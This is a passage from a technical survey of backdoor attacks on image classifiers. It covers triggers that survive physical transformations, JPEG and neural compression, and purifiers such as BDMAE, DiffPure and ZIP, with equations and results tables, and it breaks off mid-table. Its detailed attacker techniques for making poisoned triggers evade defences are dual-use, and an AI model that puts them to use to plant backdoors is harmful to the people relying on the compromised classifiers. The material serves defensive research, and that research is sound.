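- turning by up to 90° horizontally or vertically, to imitate the camera angle
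- rotation in the plane of the picture, to imitate a tilted head
- a change in brightness
- added Gaussian noise

At each training iteration, every poisoned photograph has a 50% chance of being left untransformed, so that the network also learns how the trigger looks in good conditions.

Xue and colleagues retrained the last three layers of VGGFace, an existing face recognition network, on photographs of 100 people from a dataset of YouTube faces, with 100 training pictures per person. One trigger was a 6 cm black square on the attacker's forehead. They photographed the attacker in a simple scene, facing the camera at a normal distance, and in a complex scene with difficult physical conditions. They repeated the attack with five target people.

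| Average ASR | Simple scene, without PTB | Simple scene, with PTB | Complex scene, without PTB | Complex scene, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

Each setting had only 20 photographs, so one photograph changes the ASR by 5 percentage points, but the gap in the complex scene is far too large to be noise. In *PTB*, the 2022 journal version, Xue, He and colleagues added a second face dataset. On it, the ASR in complex conditions was 13% to 21% without PTB and 78% to 86% with it. They say the attack did not affect the network's normal accuracy, but the preprint's tables give only success rates.

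With PTB, poisoning 50 photographs, or 0.5% of the training set, gave an ASR of 90% for one target person in the complex scene, against 15% without PTB. This poisoning rate is much lower than those in Li and colleagues' experiments, but the two tasks have little in common. PTB uses a pretrained network and a trigger that covers much of the forehead.

As tested, PTB transforms photographs at every training iteration, so it needs an attacker who runs the training or a victim who happens to apply the same transformations. Xue and colleagues describe their attacker as someone who only poisons data, but such an attacker could not transform the photographs during training.

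In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues used a trigger available to a poison-only attacker and varied its shape and position during training. The trigger is a patch of fluorescent ink on a traffic sign, invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. For the training pictures, they drew random four-sided shapes that covered about 5% of a square canvas and filled them with greens taken from photographs of real glowing ink. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack success rate on GTSRB averaged 97.08% over four networks when they added the patch digitally.

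The outdoor tests covered distances from 1 to 4 metres and angles up to 25° either way. The attack worked much better at night than by day, because in bright surroundings the lamp's beam was too weak at longer distances to light up the ink. Training under transformations can't fix this, since the camera no longer captures the trigger.

Real objects can work as backdoor triggers without any special training. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven everyday objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The attacker only supplied mislabelled photographs for training. With 25% of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects had an ASR of at least 98% on VGG16, while the earrings reached only 69%.

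The earrings failed because of where people wear them. When Wenger and colleagues edited the photographs to move the triggers, earrings placed on the face worked 99% of the time. Moving triggers off the face lowered the success rate from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. The networks had already learned to recognise people by features near the centre of the face, so they gave little weight to anything at the edge. A physical trigger's position therefore affects how well it works, even when the network was trained on it under many transformations.

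Xue and colleagues object that Wenger's volunteers faced the camera at a suitable distance and wore the objects just as in the training photographs. Their own results without PTB support the objection, since every trigger worked well in the simple scene but almost never in the complex one.

### What the attacker has to guess

Hardening depends on the attacker's training transformations covering whatever happens to the image later. In the workshop paper, Li and colleagues say that an attacker who knows the defender's transformations can easily train on them, but that attackers usually have to guess what they are.

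An attacker who correctly guesses the type of transformation can still fail if the defender goes beyond the range used in training. Li and colleagues trained their attacks with shrinkage of up to four pixels, then tested them against a defender who shrank the images further. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed high up to four pixels and fell sharply beyond that. The network had evidently learned to recognise the patch only over the range of sizes and positions it had seen.

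The attacker can respond by training on a wider range of transformations, which weakens the attack little if there are many poisoned pictures. When Li and colleagues raised the maximum shrinkage in training above four pixels, the attack success rate of BadNets+ against ShrinkPad-4 stayed near 100%. Shrinking images further lowers the defender's clean accuracy. But if the attacker also transforms the clean training pictures, the network learns to cope with shrunken images, and the defender can then shrink further with less loss of clean accuracy. The smaller loss in Chen, Shao and colleagues' PhysicalBA network is consistent with this.

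A mismatch in range could also explain why published results for the hardened patch disagree so much. Chen, Shao and colleagues tested PhysicalBA against ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 and measured an attack success rate of 13.67%, barely above the 13.37% for ordinary BadNets. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, with larger images, PhysicalBA kept 56.73% and BadNets only 2.65%. They report neither the range used in training nor the shrinkage used in defence, so the paper doesn't show whether the defender went beyond the trained range.

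Defenders can also choose from many transformations besides flips and shrinkage. In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested 71 image transformations and selected six. They used some to retrain the suspect network briefly on clean pictures and others to alter each input before classification. The combination substantially reduced the success of eight attacks. Qiu and colleagues list BadNets, Trojan and invisible-perturbation attacks among the types they covered, but no patch trained under transformations. Their result also depends partly on the retraining, which a defender who can only alter inputs cannot do.

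Attackers don't need to anticipate every transformation, because noise and colour shifts leave even a static patch in place. Under the strongest brightness change that Li and colleagues tested, ordinary BadNets still succeeded every time, and the label-consistent attack succeeded 92.6% of the time.

Wenger and colleagues provide the best evidence that triggers can survive transformations not used in training. They trained on pictures with flips, rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 10% of the picture, then tested with blur, JPEG compression and noise. The sunglasses and the bandana kept a high ASR even when these distortions were strong enough to visibly reduce accuracy on clean photographs. For some of the smaller triggers, ASR and clean accuracy fell together. A large object with a distinctive shape remains recognisable in a blurred photograph, as a face does, so this kind of survival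 depends more on the choice of trigger than on the training.

Training on moved patches helps least against a purifier that regenerates the image, because the purifier removes the patch itself. In Chen, Shao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, PhysicalBA, which trains this way, had an attack success rate of 25.24% after ZIP purification, compared with 19.06% for BadNets.

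## Triggers that survive image compression

Lossy compression removes fine detail from a picture without moving the trigger, whereas flipping and shrinking move the trigger but keep most of its detail. A defender can use JPEG as a purifier with almost no compute. Many pictures also go through JPEG before they reach a classifier, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor.

### How JPEG discards fine detail

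A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, usually halves the resolution of the colour, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It then rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. This step is called the discrete cosine transform, and it gives one number, a coefficient, for each pattern:

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}p(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

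Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the pixel value minus 128. The indices *u* and *v* run from 0 to 7 and set how quickly the wave varies across and down the block. *C* is 1/√2 when its argument is 0 and 1 otherwise. Pattern (0, 0) is a flat tone, pattern (1, 1) is a gentle shading from corner to corner, and pattern (7, 7) alternates from one pixel to the next, like a chessboard.

A decoder could recover the block exactly from these coefficients, but the encoder loses information when it divides each one by a quantisation step, *q*(*u*, *v*), and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder then multiplies that whole number by the step. The steps are small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones, because people rarely notice errors in fine detail. Lowering the quality setting makes the steps larger.

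Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to the brightness of one block, with a coefficient of 20. The pattern is either the coarse (1, 1) or the fine (7, 7). The two have equal energy, since the squared pixel changes add up to 400 in both cases, a typical change of 2.5 grey levels out of 255. They even change the pixels by the same 64 amounts, only in a different arrangement. With illustrative steps of 12 and 100, a flat grey block gives:

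| | Coarse pattern (1, 1) | Fine pattern (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 20 | 20 |
| Quantisation step | 12 | 100 |
| Coefficient ÷ step | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| After rounding | 2 | 0 |
| Coefficient after decoding | 24 | 0 |

After decoding, the coarse pattern is slightly too strong and the fine one is gone. In a real photograph, the encoder rounds the sum of the trigger's coefficient and the picture's own. A shift of 20 always moves the coarse coefficient by one or two steps, which changes the decoded picture. The fine trigger changes the result only if the picture's own coefficient lies between 30 and 50, or in that range shifted by a multiple of 100. Such values are uncommon because natural pictures contain little of the finest pattern.

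JPEG compression most heavily rounds the details that people are least likely to notice, which is a problem for an attacker who wants an invisible trigger. FTrojan, for example, puts part of its trigger into a fine pattern in the colour channels, where JPEG compresses the most.

### Compression before training and at test time

Compression can interfere with a backdoor before training or at test time. If a website compresses the poisoned images, the trigger may vanish before the network can learn it. If a defender compresses only the test inputs, the network still learns the backdoor, but a triggered input may no longer activate it.

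If images are compressed before training, the trigger only has to leave some consistent trace, because the network learns from whatever remains. But if they are compressed only at test time, the trigger must still resemble the version in the training set closely enough to activate the backdoor.

In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed both clean and poisoned training pictures with Mbt-2018, a neural network that compresses images, and then trained a ResNet-18 on the decoded pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 77.58% for WaNet's warp, 44.17% for BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, and 12.53% for FTrojan. If FTrojan's rate includes test pictures from the target class, as some papers' rates do, it is close to what a clean network would score.

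Attacks that use compression artefacts as the trigger also did badly, with ECA reaching only 23.20% and CBA 27.10%. They rely on a contrast between compressed poisoned pictures and uncompressed clean ones, so compressing all the pictures weakens the trigger by giving the clean ones artefacts too. The version of CBA tested was not the original design, which optimises the compression and the classifier together.

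### Compressed copies in the training set

An attacker who runs the training can prepare the network for compression at test time. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) first trained a clean network and disturbed one frequency at a time to find those that caused the most errors. It then overwrote these frequencies with fixed values in the poisoned images. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a ResNet-18 had an attack success rate of 99.44% and a clean accuracy of 94.38%.

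At a JPEG setting described as 20% compression, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped to almost zero. Passing the image through an autoencoder had a similar effect. Adding compressed copies of the triggered images to the training set kept ASR above 80% even beyond 25% compression. By that point clean accuracy had dropped by 10%, so a defender could not compress harder without losing more accuracy on clean images.

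The attacker pays in poisoned pictures. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with no processing at test time:

| Share of training set poisoned | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, with JPEG copies | ASR, with JPEG and autoencoder copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 72.31% | 18.02% | 3.08% |
| 1% | 99.44% | 96.48% | 90.11% |
| 3% | 99.79% | 99.34% | 98.46% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the network has only 100 poisoned pictures to learn several versions of the trigger from. The patches trained at many positions in the previous section had the same problem, and in both cases a larger poisoning budget made up for it.

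### Pulling the features together

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, also train on compressed copies, but add a term to the loss that tells the network to treat a triggered picture and its compressed copy alike. They call this feature-consistency training. For a triggered picture *x_b* and its compressed copy *x_bc*, the loss is

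$$L=L_0(x_b)+L_0(x_{bc})+\alpha\sum_i \lambda_i\,\lVert E_i(x_b)-E_i(x_{bc})\rVert_2$$

where *L*₀ is the usual classification loss, *E_i* is the network's internal features at layer *i*, and *λ_i* sets the weight of each layer. The weight *α* of the whole term was 0.1. They apply it only to the last one or two layers, because the early layers respond more strongly to fine detail, which compression alters.

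In the attack by Xue and colleagues, the attacker controls training and starts from a clean network. On CIFAR-10, they used a Gaussian noise pattern as the trigger, with 1,000 triggered pictures and 3,000 compressed copies split among JPEG, JPEG2000 and WebP. At JPEG quality 50, the attack success rate (ASR) was 6.63% with ordinary backdoor training and 98.77% with their method, while clean accuracy went from 84.35% to 83.41%. On a face recognition task with 100 people, ASR after JPEG compression rose from 11.45% to 81.75%, but it was much lower at qualities below 50.

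It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the extra loss term, because the ordinary attack in the comparison also had no compressed copies in its training set. Hammoud and Ghanem's results suggest that the copies alone would account for much of the improvement. The number of copies certainly matters, since ASR after JPEG was 74.98% with 300 copies instead of 3,000, and already 95.02% with 600.

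Training on JPEG copies partly carries over to other compression formats. JPEG2000 replaces JPEG's cosine transform with wavelets, and WebP borrows its method from a video format. When Xue and colleagues trained with JPEG copies only, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 67.9% after JPEG2000 and 72.4% after WebP. The face recognition results were similar, at 66.3% and 68.8%. All of these rates are far above those of the attack trained without compressed copies, but about 30 points below the CIFAR-10 rates achieved by training on the same format used in the test.

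### Moving the trigger to coarser patterns

An attacker who only poisons data cannot add terms to the loss, but can choose a trigger that loses less in compression. The Checkerboard attack shows what that choice costs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, wanted a pattern that a network would learn from very few pictures, without wrong labels. They looked for the pattern that stands out most from the natural variation between pictures:

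$$\max_{\delta}\ \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Here *δ* is the pattern, with each entry between −1 and 1, and Σ is the covariance of natural pictures. The inverse gives most weight to directions in which natural pictures vary least. The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The task then becomes maximising

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours}}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

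where *g_i* is the change to pixel *i*, the same in all three colour channels, and *λ* and *β* are positive constants. Each pair of neighbours contributes most when one is +1 and the other −1. A pixel-by-pixel checkerboard achieves this for every horizontal and vertical pair at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants are.

Yang and colleagues tested a checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10 that reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.72% with 20 poisoned pictures and pixel changes of at most 10 grey levels. The seven other attacks they tested under the same limit reached at most 10.18%. But the argument for why the checkerboard is easy to learn also implies that it is the finest pattern a picture can hold, and JPEG compression defeated it at every quality they tried except 95. They then tested a coarser version that alternates every two pixels instead of every pixel.

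| JPEG quality | Clean accuracy | ASR, fine pattern (20 poisoned pictures) | ASR, coarse pattern (100 poisoned pictures) | ASR, coarse pattern at double strength in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.73% | 0.85% | 3.10% | 52.67% |
| 75 | 91.49% | 0.80% | 23.87% | 94.64% |
| 85 | 92.41% | 0.64% | 47.54% | 98.44% |
| 95 | 93.86% | 44.77% | 52.81% | 98.01% |

The clean accuracies are for the network with the fine pattern, and those for the coarse one are almost the same. Doubling the fine pattern's strength still left its ASR below 1% at quality 50, 75 and 85.

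The coarse pattern's advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because it used five times as many poisoned pictures. With 20 poisoned pictures each and no compression, the coarse pattern had an ASR of 33.93% and the fine one had 95.72%. Yang and colleagues did not test the fine pattern under JPEG with 100 poisoned pictures, so the table does not separate the effect of a coarser pattern from that of a larger budget. At the strength used in training, even the coarse pattern failed at JPEG quality 50.

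Rounding to zero doesn't fully explain the fine pattern's collapse. A checkerboard of ±10 grey levels is stronger than the faint pattern in the worked example. Its largest coefficient is about 66, which a step of 100 would round up to 1, so a distorted trace should remain. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they compressed the training pictures, the test pictures or both. Clean accuracy of 91.49% at quality 75 suggests they compressed both, because a network trained only on uncompressed pictures usually loses more accuracy. In that case, 20 pictures may have been too few to teach the network the distorted version.

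Deleting only the finest frequencies of each picture removes a fine checkerboard more precisely than JPEG does. When Yang and colleagues made a small cut of this kind, the fine pattern's ASR fell to 1.18% and clean accuracy was 94.72%, as good as with no defence. Under the same cut, the coarse pattern kept an ASR of 51.54%, or 97.76% when the pattern was twice as strong.

Attackers can also choose a trigger's frequencies by measurement. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacks neural networks that compress images, rather than classifiers. One of its triggers makes the compressed file far too large. With this trigger, one model's output reached 6.21 bits per pixel, but only 0.80 if the defender first compressed the picture with JPEG at quality 50. Yu and colleagues then measured how much JPEG, blur and noise change each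 frequency, moved the trigger to the frequencies that changed least, and trained the model further on processed pictures. The new version still reached 2.53 bits per pixel after the same JPEG step.

### Steering the encoder

Some image formats let an encoder use more data for chosen regions, for instance to keep a face sharp while the background blurs. Li and colleagues use this feature, called region-of-interest coding, to carry a backdoor through compression. Their attacker controls the encoding and supplies a dataset as compressed files. The victim opens the files with an ordinary decoder and trains as usual.

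One version of the attack preserves an existing trigger. The encoder uses more bits for the most finely detailed parts of a poisoned image, so the trigger loses less detail. With Mbt-2018 on CIFAR-10, this raised FTrojan's attack success rate from 12.53% to 94.91% and BppAttack's from 44.17% to 96.23%. Clean accuracy for FTrojan fell by less than one percentage point.

The network might learn the uneven coding and ignore the original pattern, which would make the coding itself a trigger. To prevent this, Li and colleagues encode each clean picture with the bit allocation of a randomly chosen poisoned one. This precaution works only in part, because in an ablation that removed the original triggers but kept the uneven coding, ASR was still 41% to 48%, compared with 84% to 94% for the complete attack. Li and colleagues conclude that the method mainly preserves the original trigger, but the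 uneven coding adds a good deal of signal of its own.

The other version adds the trigger during compression, not to the original picture. The encoder divides a poisoned picture into squares and alternates between giving them more and fewer bits, but it treats clean pictures evenly. After decoding, some squares are slightly sharper than their neighbours, and the network learns this pattern as the trigger. With ordinary JPEG on CIFAR-10, ASR was 97.23% and clean accuracy was 91.76%, compared with 91.74% for a network without a backdoor.

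A poison-only attacker can also redesign the trigger for a known codec, the program that compresses and decompresses the picture. Li and colleagues optimised the trigger of Narcissus, a clean-label attack, while passing the pictures through a neural codec. On GTSRB, ASR rose from 23.54% to 67.53% when the victim's files went through the same codec, but was only 11.07% with a different codec. The drop was much sharper than Xue and colleagues saw with unfamiliar formats, though their attacker controlled the training and the network had learned from compressed triggers.

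### Recompression and frequency detection

An attacker who steers the encoder controls one compression step, but a website or a defender may compress the picture again without following the attacker's bit allocation. Li and colleagues tested this on GTSRB by adding a JPEG step. They also trained a linear detector on the strength of each frequency to separate attack pictures from clean ones.

The detector column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attack pictures the detector catches and the share of clean pictures it lets through. Random guessing would score 50%. "Coarse" means a 2×2 grid of large squares, and "fine" means an 8×8 grid of small ones.

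| Attack | ASR, no recompression | ASR, quality 90 | ASR, quality 75 | ASR, quality 50 | Detector's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, preserved by the encoder | 89.34% | 25.56% | 17.87% | 10.83% | 58.7% |
| Created by the encoder, coarse squares | 100% | 97.08% | 95.65% | 79.59% | 86.9% |
| Created by the encoder, fine squares | 100% | 96.57% | 88.87% | 73.27% | 71.0% |

The preserved FTrojan trigger is still a faint, fine pattern, and a second compression destroys most of it. The triggers that the encoder creates survive recompression much better, and weakening them reduces clean accuracy. Recompression at quality 50 lowered clean accuracy by 6.38 to 9.11 points, and the coarse squares still had an attack success rate of nearly 80%.

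Coarse squares resist recompression best, but the detector finds them most easily. They also resist blurring better than fine squares. When Li and colleagues strongly blurred all the training images, the attack success rate was 96.21% with coarse squares and 80.73% with fine ones.

A balanced accuracy of 86.9% is of limited use for cleaning a dataset. If 500 of 10,000 pictures were poisoned and the detector were equally accurate on poisoned and clean pictures, it would catch about 435 poisoned pictures and wrongly flag about 1,245 clean ones. At 71.0%, it would catch 355 and wrongly flag 2,755. The defender could discard this many pictures from a large dataset, but the remaining poisoned ones might be enough for the attack to work. Li and colleagues' attack still reached 98.91% on CIFAR-10 with 2% of the pictures poisoned, the lowest rate they tried.

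These scores also depend on the defender having examples of the attack. The detector trained on fine squares scored 60.5% on coarse ones and 52.5% on the preserved FTrojan trigger. A more elaborate detector might transfer better, which Li and colleagues don't rule out.

Detectors that need no examples also perform poorly on faint patterns. FREAK, which tests how a network's prediction responds to changes in the frequencies of an input, was built for high-frequency triggers. Yang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it caught 49.05% of pictures with the fine checkerboard trigger and wrongly flagged 13.86% of clean ones.

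### The price in stealth

JPEG compression preserves the parts of an image that people notice, so coarse patterns survive it. In Xue and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at JPEG quality 50, without any special training, a visible "TEST" logo kept an ASR of 85.58%, while the Gaussian noise trigger fell to 6.63%.

Researchers usually measure stealth by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between a picture before and after the attacker alters it. Higher values mean smaller changes. On ImageNet, Hammoud and Ghanem report 44.87 decibels for FTrojan and 18.05 for FIBA, an attack that blends the coarse content of another image into the picture. These values correspond to typical changes of about 1.5 and 32 grey levels per pixel. This is only rough evidence that low-frequency triggers are easier to see, because FIBA differs from FTrojan in more than frequency, but Hammoud and Ghanem also found that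 including low frequencies in their own trigger made it much more visible.

PSNR can hide this trade-off because it doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged. The two patterns in the worked example both have a PSNR of about 40, but smooth shading is usually easier to see than a pixel-sized texture. Yang and colleagues' coarse and fine checkerboards also have nearly the same PSNR at equal strength. A claim that a compression-resistant trigger is invisible therefore needs a test with human viewers as well as a PSNR value. In Li and colleagues' test, their encoder-made trigger scored 52.4% and a BadNets patch scored 8.3%, where a higher score means the trigger was harder to spot.

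A visible trigger is riskier for the attacker in the training set, which a person may inspect, than at test time, when an automated system often classifies its inputs with nobody watching. Yang and colleagues' attacker therefore keeps the trigger faint in the poisoned training pictures and doubles its strength only at test time.

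## Which part of a trigger a reconstruction model leaves in place

JPEG discards detail according to a fixed table, so an attacker can work out in advance which patterns it will keep. A reconstruction model instead rebuilds an input using what it learned about typical images from a large training set. Each kind of reconstruction model copies part of the input and generates the rest, and a trigger survives if enough of it falls in the copied part.

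### Autoencoders and the common directions

An autoencoder rebuilds each picture from a code that holds fewer numbers than the picture, so some information is lost. It is trained to make its output match ordinary pictures as closely as possible, so it learns to discard the information whose loss adds least to the average error.

For a linear autoencoder, one that only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, mathematics gives an exact answer. The best one keeps the directions in which ordinary pictures vary most and drops the others. If the columns of *U* are those directions (at right angles and of length 1) and *m* is the average picture, a triggered picture *x* + *p* comes out as

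$$m+UU^\top(x-m)+UU^\top p$$

The last term is what remains of the trigger *p*. Ordinary pictures differ a lot in overall brightness and in large soft shapes, so a trigger that darkens the left half of the picture survives almost intact. A fine checkerboard disappears because ordinary pictures differ very little in pixel-by-pixel alternation. Yang and colleagues chose the checkerboard because ordinary pictures vary least in its direction, which is also why an autoencoder removes it.

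Practical autoencoders are not linear, so what remains of the trigger also depends on the picture, but training still pushes them to drop rare patterns. A longer code would preserve more of both the picture and the trigger. The autoencoder that Li, Zhai and colleagues tested stopped the corner-patch trigger but also lowered accuracy on clean images.

### BDMAE and the regions it leaves alone

*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduces BDMAE, which avoids that loss by replacing only the suspicious parts of a picture. It uses a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, which divides a picture into 196 patches (14×14) and can restore recognisable content from a quarter of them. The defender needs only the classifier's predicted labels.

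1. BDMAE hides a random 147 of the 196 patches, lets the autoencoder refill them, and repeats this 25 times.
2. It gives each patch two scores. One is high if the refilled patch looks different from the original, and the other is high if hiding the patch tends to change the predicted label.
3. Over ten rounds for each score, it hides half of the highest-scoring patches, preferring neighbours. If the label changes, their scores go up, and otherwise they go down.
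4. It refills the patches whose average score exceeds a threshold, up to a quarter of the picture, and copies the rest unchanged.

This takes just under 50 predictions per picture, which matters to a customer who pays for each one. The two scores make up for each other's weaknesses. A one-pixel trigger changes the label but hardly changes a patch's appearance. A large trigger changes the appearance, but random masks rarely cover enough of it to change the label.

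On CIFAR-10, BDMAE cut the average success rate of small patch triggers from 99.0% to 0.7% in a test on 500 pictures. It did less well against triggers made of scattered coloured fragments that differ from picture to picture, which still succeeded more than 20% of the time on GTSRB. It also refills parts of clean pictures by mistake. With classifiers that had no backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.7% to 69.8% on 100 ImageNet classes.

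An overlay on the whole picture defeats BDMAE. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, tested BDMAE against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, and the attack's success rate fell only from 99.96% to 99.88%. The limit in step 4 explains part of this, because at least three quarters of the overlay stays in the picture even if every patch scores high. Hiding patches may also fail to change the label if the visible quarter of the overlay is enough to activate the backdoor.

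Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BDMAE is meant for local triggers. They report that it reduced the success rate of an attack they call Blended from 68.4% to 14.3% on ten ImageNet classes. That result is consistent with the limitation because their trigger was a 15×15 patch of noise in the lower right corner.

### Adding noise and denoising

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually buries a picture in noise. After *t* steps of that process, the picture is

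$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where *ε* is random noise and *ᾱ_t* falls from 1 towards 0 as *t* grows. A network estimates the noise in *x_t* and removes it step by step. DiffPure, a 2022 defence against adversarial examples, adds a moderate amount of noise to an input and then runs the denoising steps.

A trigger can remain detectable after moderate noise is added, even if its effect on each pixel is small. Suppose *ᾱ_t* is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A trigger that brightens a whole CIFAR-10 picture by 8 grey levels changes each value by only about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, which is too little to detect from a single pixel. But it changes all 3,072 values in the same direction, so a detector that knew the pattern and combined the evidence from all of them would detect it at about 10 standard deviations. A white 3×3 patch on a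 mid-grey background would reach about 16.

Both triggers are still present after the noise, so the outcome depends on the denoising. A slightly brighter picture is ordinary, so the denoiser is unlikely to darken it. Faint random speckle looks like noise, so the denoiser smooths it away. A white patch is unusual but too strong to pass for noise, so it tends to stay.

An ablation in *BDFirewall* fits this account. The full defence has three stages, and the last adds noise over 20 steps and then removes it. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 when only that stage is used. SIG's trigger is a smooth wave of light and dark stripes.

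| Trigger | No defence | Light noise, then denoising |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet (slight warp) | 89.71% | 1.35% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 99.77% | 1.02% |
| Blended (faint cartoon) | 99.92% | 53.14% |
| SIG (smooth stripes) | 99.91% | 98.88% |
| BadNets (3×3 patch) | 95.03% | 95.03% |

Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with DiffPure on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After purification, a 9×9 patch on 256×256 images still had an attack success rate of 91.41%, and a random overlay had 43.82%.

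Adding more noise would hide both the patch and the object. In tests by Sun and colleagues, DiffPure changed the facial features that a face recognition network relies on and sometimes failed to restore the digits on traffic signs.

SampDetox tries to avoid this by adding light noise (20 steps) everywhere and strong noise (120 steps) only where it locates a visible trigger. *BDFirewall* criticises SampDetox's measure of visibility, which compares whole pictures. A small patch barely affects that comparison, so the patch may receive too little noise.

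### How ZIP splits a picture

ZIP, the defence that Shi and colleagues introduced, destroys detail with a known operation instead of random noise. The operation, *A*, is linear. In the simplest case it is 2×2 average pooling, which replaces each block of four pixels with their average. A second operation, *A*†, goes back to full size by copying each average into all four pixels. Applying one after the other gives a blurred picture, *A*†*Ax*. Any picture is the sum of this blurred version and whatever the blur removed:

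$$x=A^\dagger A\,x+(I-A^\dagger A)\,x$$

Here *I* is the identity operator, which leaves the picture unchanged. The first part is the range-space part, or coarse layer, and the second is the null-space part, or detail layer, which *A* turns into zero. A defender who has blurred a picture still knows its coarse layer exactly but has lost all of its detail layer.

ZIP copies the coarse layer from the input and has a pre-trained diffusion model generate the detail. It starts from pure noise, and at each step it corrects the working picture *x_t* before denoising it further:

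$$\hat x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A^\dagger A(x+p)+(I-A^\dagger A)\,x_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,A^\dagger A\,\epsilon_t$$

The first term inserts the input's coarse layer, scaled for step *t*, and the second keeps the detail generated so far. The third adds the coarse part of the network's noise estimate, *ε_t*, so that the corrected image has the right amount of noise for that step.

The first term includes the coarse layer of the trigger. An ideal purifier would subtract it, but the defender doesn't know *p*, so ZIP leaves it in. Shi and colleagues argue that this does little harm. The term is tiny in the early steps, when *ᾱ_t* is close to 0. Triggers are also usually faint, and blurring removes most of the fine patterns that make up typical triggers.

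Their Corollary 3.2.1 gives the final result as

$$\hat x_0=x_0+A^\dagger A\,p+\delta,\qquad A\delta=0$$

where *x*₀ is the ideally purified picture and *δ* is an error confined to the detail layer. Applying *A* to both sides gives *Ax̂*₀ = *A*(*x* + *p*), which means that the purified picture and the triggered picture have exactly the same blurred version. If a backdoor responds only to the coarse layer, ZIP in this form leaves it fully active, however good the diffusion model is. The theorem behind the corollary limits the error only in the coarse layer, so it does not guarantee that the generated detail is right either.

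### A block of four pixels

This example compares two triggers of equal strength on a block with the pixel values 100, 104, 108 and 112. The fine trigger changes the pixels by +8, −8, −8 and +8, and the flat one adds 8 to each. The last row assumes that the diffusion model restores the clean detail perfectly.

| | No trigger | Fine trigger | Flat trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100, 104, 108, 112 | 108, 96, 100, 120 | 108, 112, 116, 120 |
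| Average | 106 | 106 | 114 |
| Remainder *A*†*Ap* | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +8, +8, +8, +8 |
| Output | 100, 104, 108, 112 | 100, 104, 108, 112 | 108, 112, 116, 120 |

The fine trigger vanishes and the flat one passes unchanged, even though both change each pixel by the same amount. Many triggers survive only in part. For example, a change of +8 to a single pixel becomes +2 on all four pixels, which keeps a quarter of its energy (the sum of the squared changes).

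A trigger's position can also affect whether it survives pooling. The coarse checkerboard that Yang and colleagues tested against JPEG alternates every two pixels. If its squares line up with 2×2 pooling blocks, pooling preserves it, but if it starts one pixel further along, every block averages to zero. Pooling over 4×4 blocks removes it wherever it starts. Larger blocks don't remove a plain patch that is big enough, because a patch 2*k* − 1 pixels wide always contains at least one complete *k*×*k* block, which passes at full strength.

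ZIP can also convert the image to grey, where *A* averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel. This removes a change of +9 in red and −9 in green but keeps a change of +9 in all three colours, even in fine patterns that blurring would remove.

ZIP averages the two corrected pictures at each step, so combining the two operations is less strict than it sounds. Only fine colour detail is missing from both coarse layers. A fine brightness pattern remains in one of them, so each correction still pulls the working picture halfway towards the input.

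### Guidance strength

The copied layer keeps the purified picture faithful to the input, and it also gives a trigger a way through. ZIP has a setting, *λ*, that weakens the copying towards the end, when the omitted trigger term is no longer small:

$$\tilde x_t=(1-\bar\alpha_t^{\,\lambda})\,\hat x_t+\bar\alpha_t^{\,\lambda}\,x_t$$

At *λ* = 0 the input has no effect on the diffusion model's output, and a very large *λ* gives full guidance, the case the corollary covers. Shi and colleagues used *λ* = 2 against Blended and *λ* = 10 against the patch attacks. When *ᾱ_t* reaches 0.9, the corrected picture has a weight of 19% with *λ* = 2 and 65% with *λ* = 10.

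Full guidance amounts to DDNM, an existing method for restoring damaged pictures that relies on the same split. Shi and colleagues compared the two on Imagenette against an overlay of random values at 20% opacity:

| Purifier | Benign accuracy | ASR | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14% | 99.85% | 10.19% |
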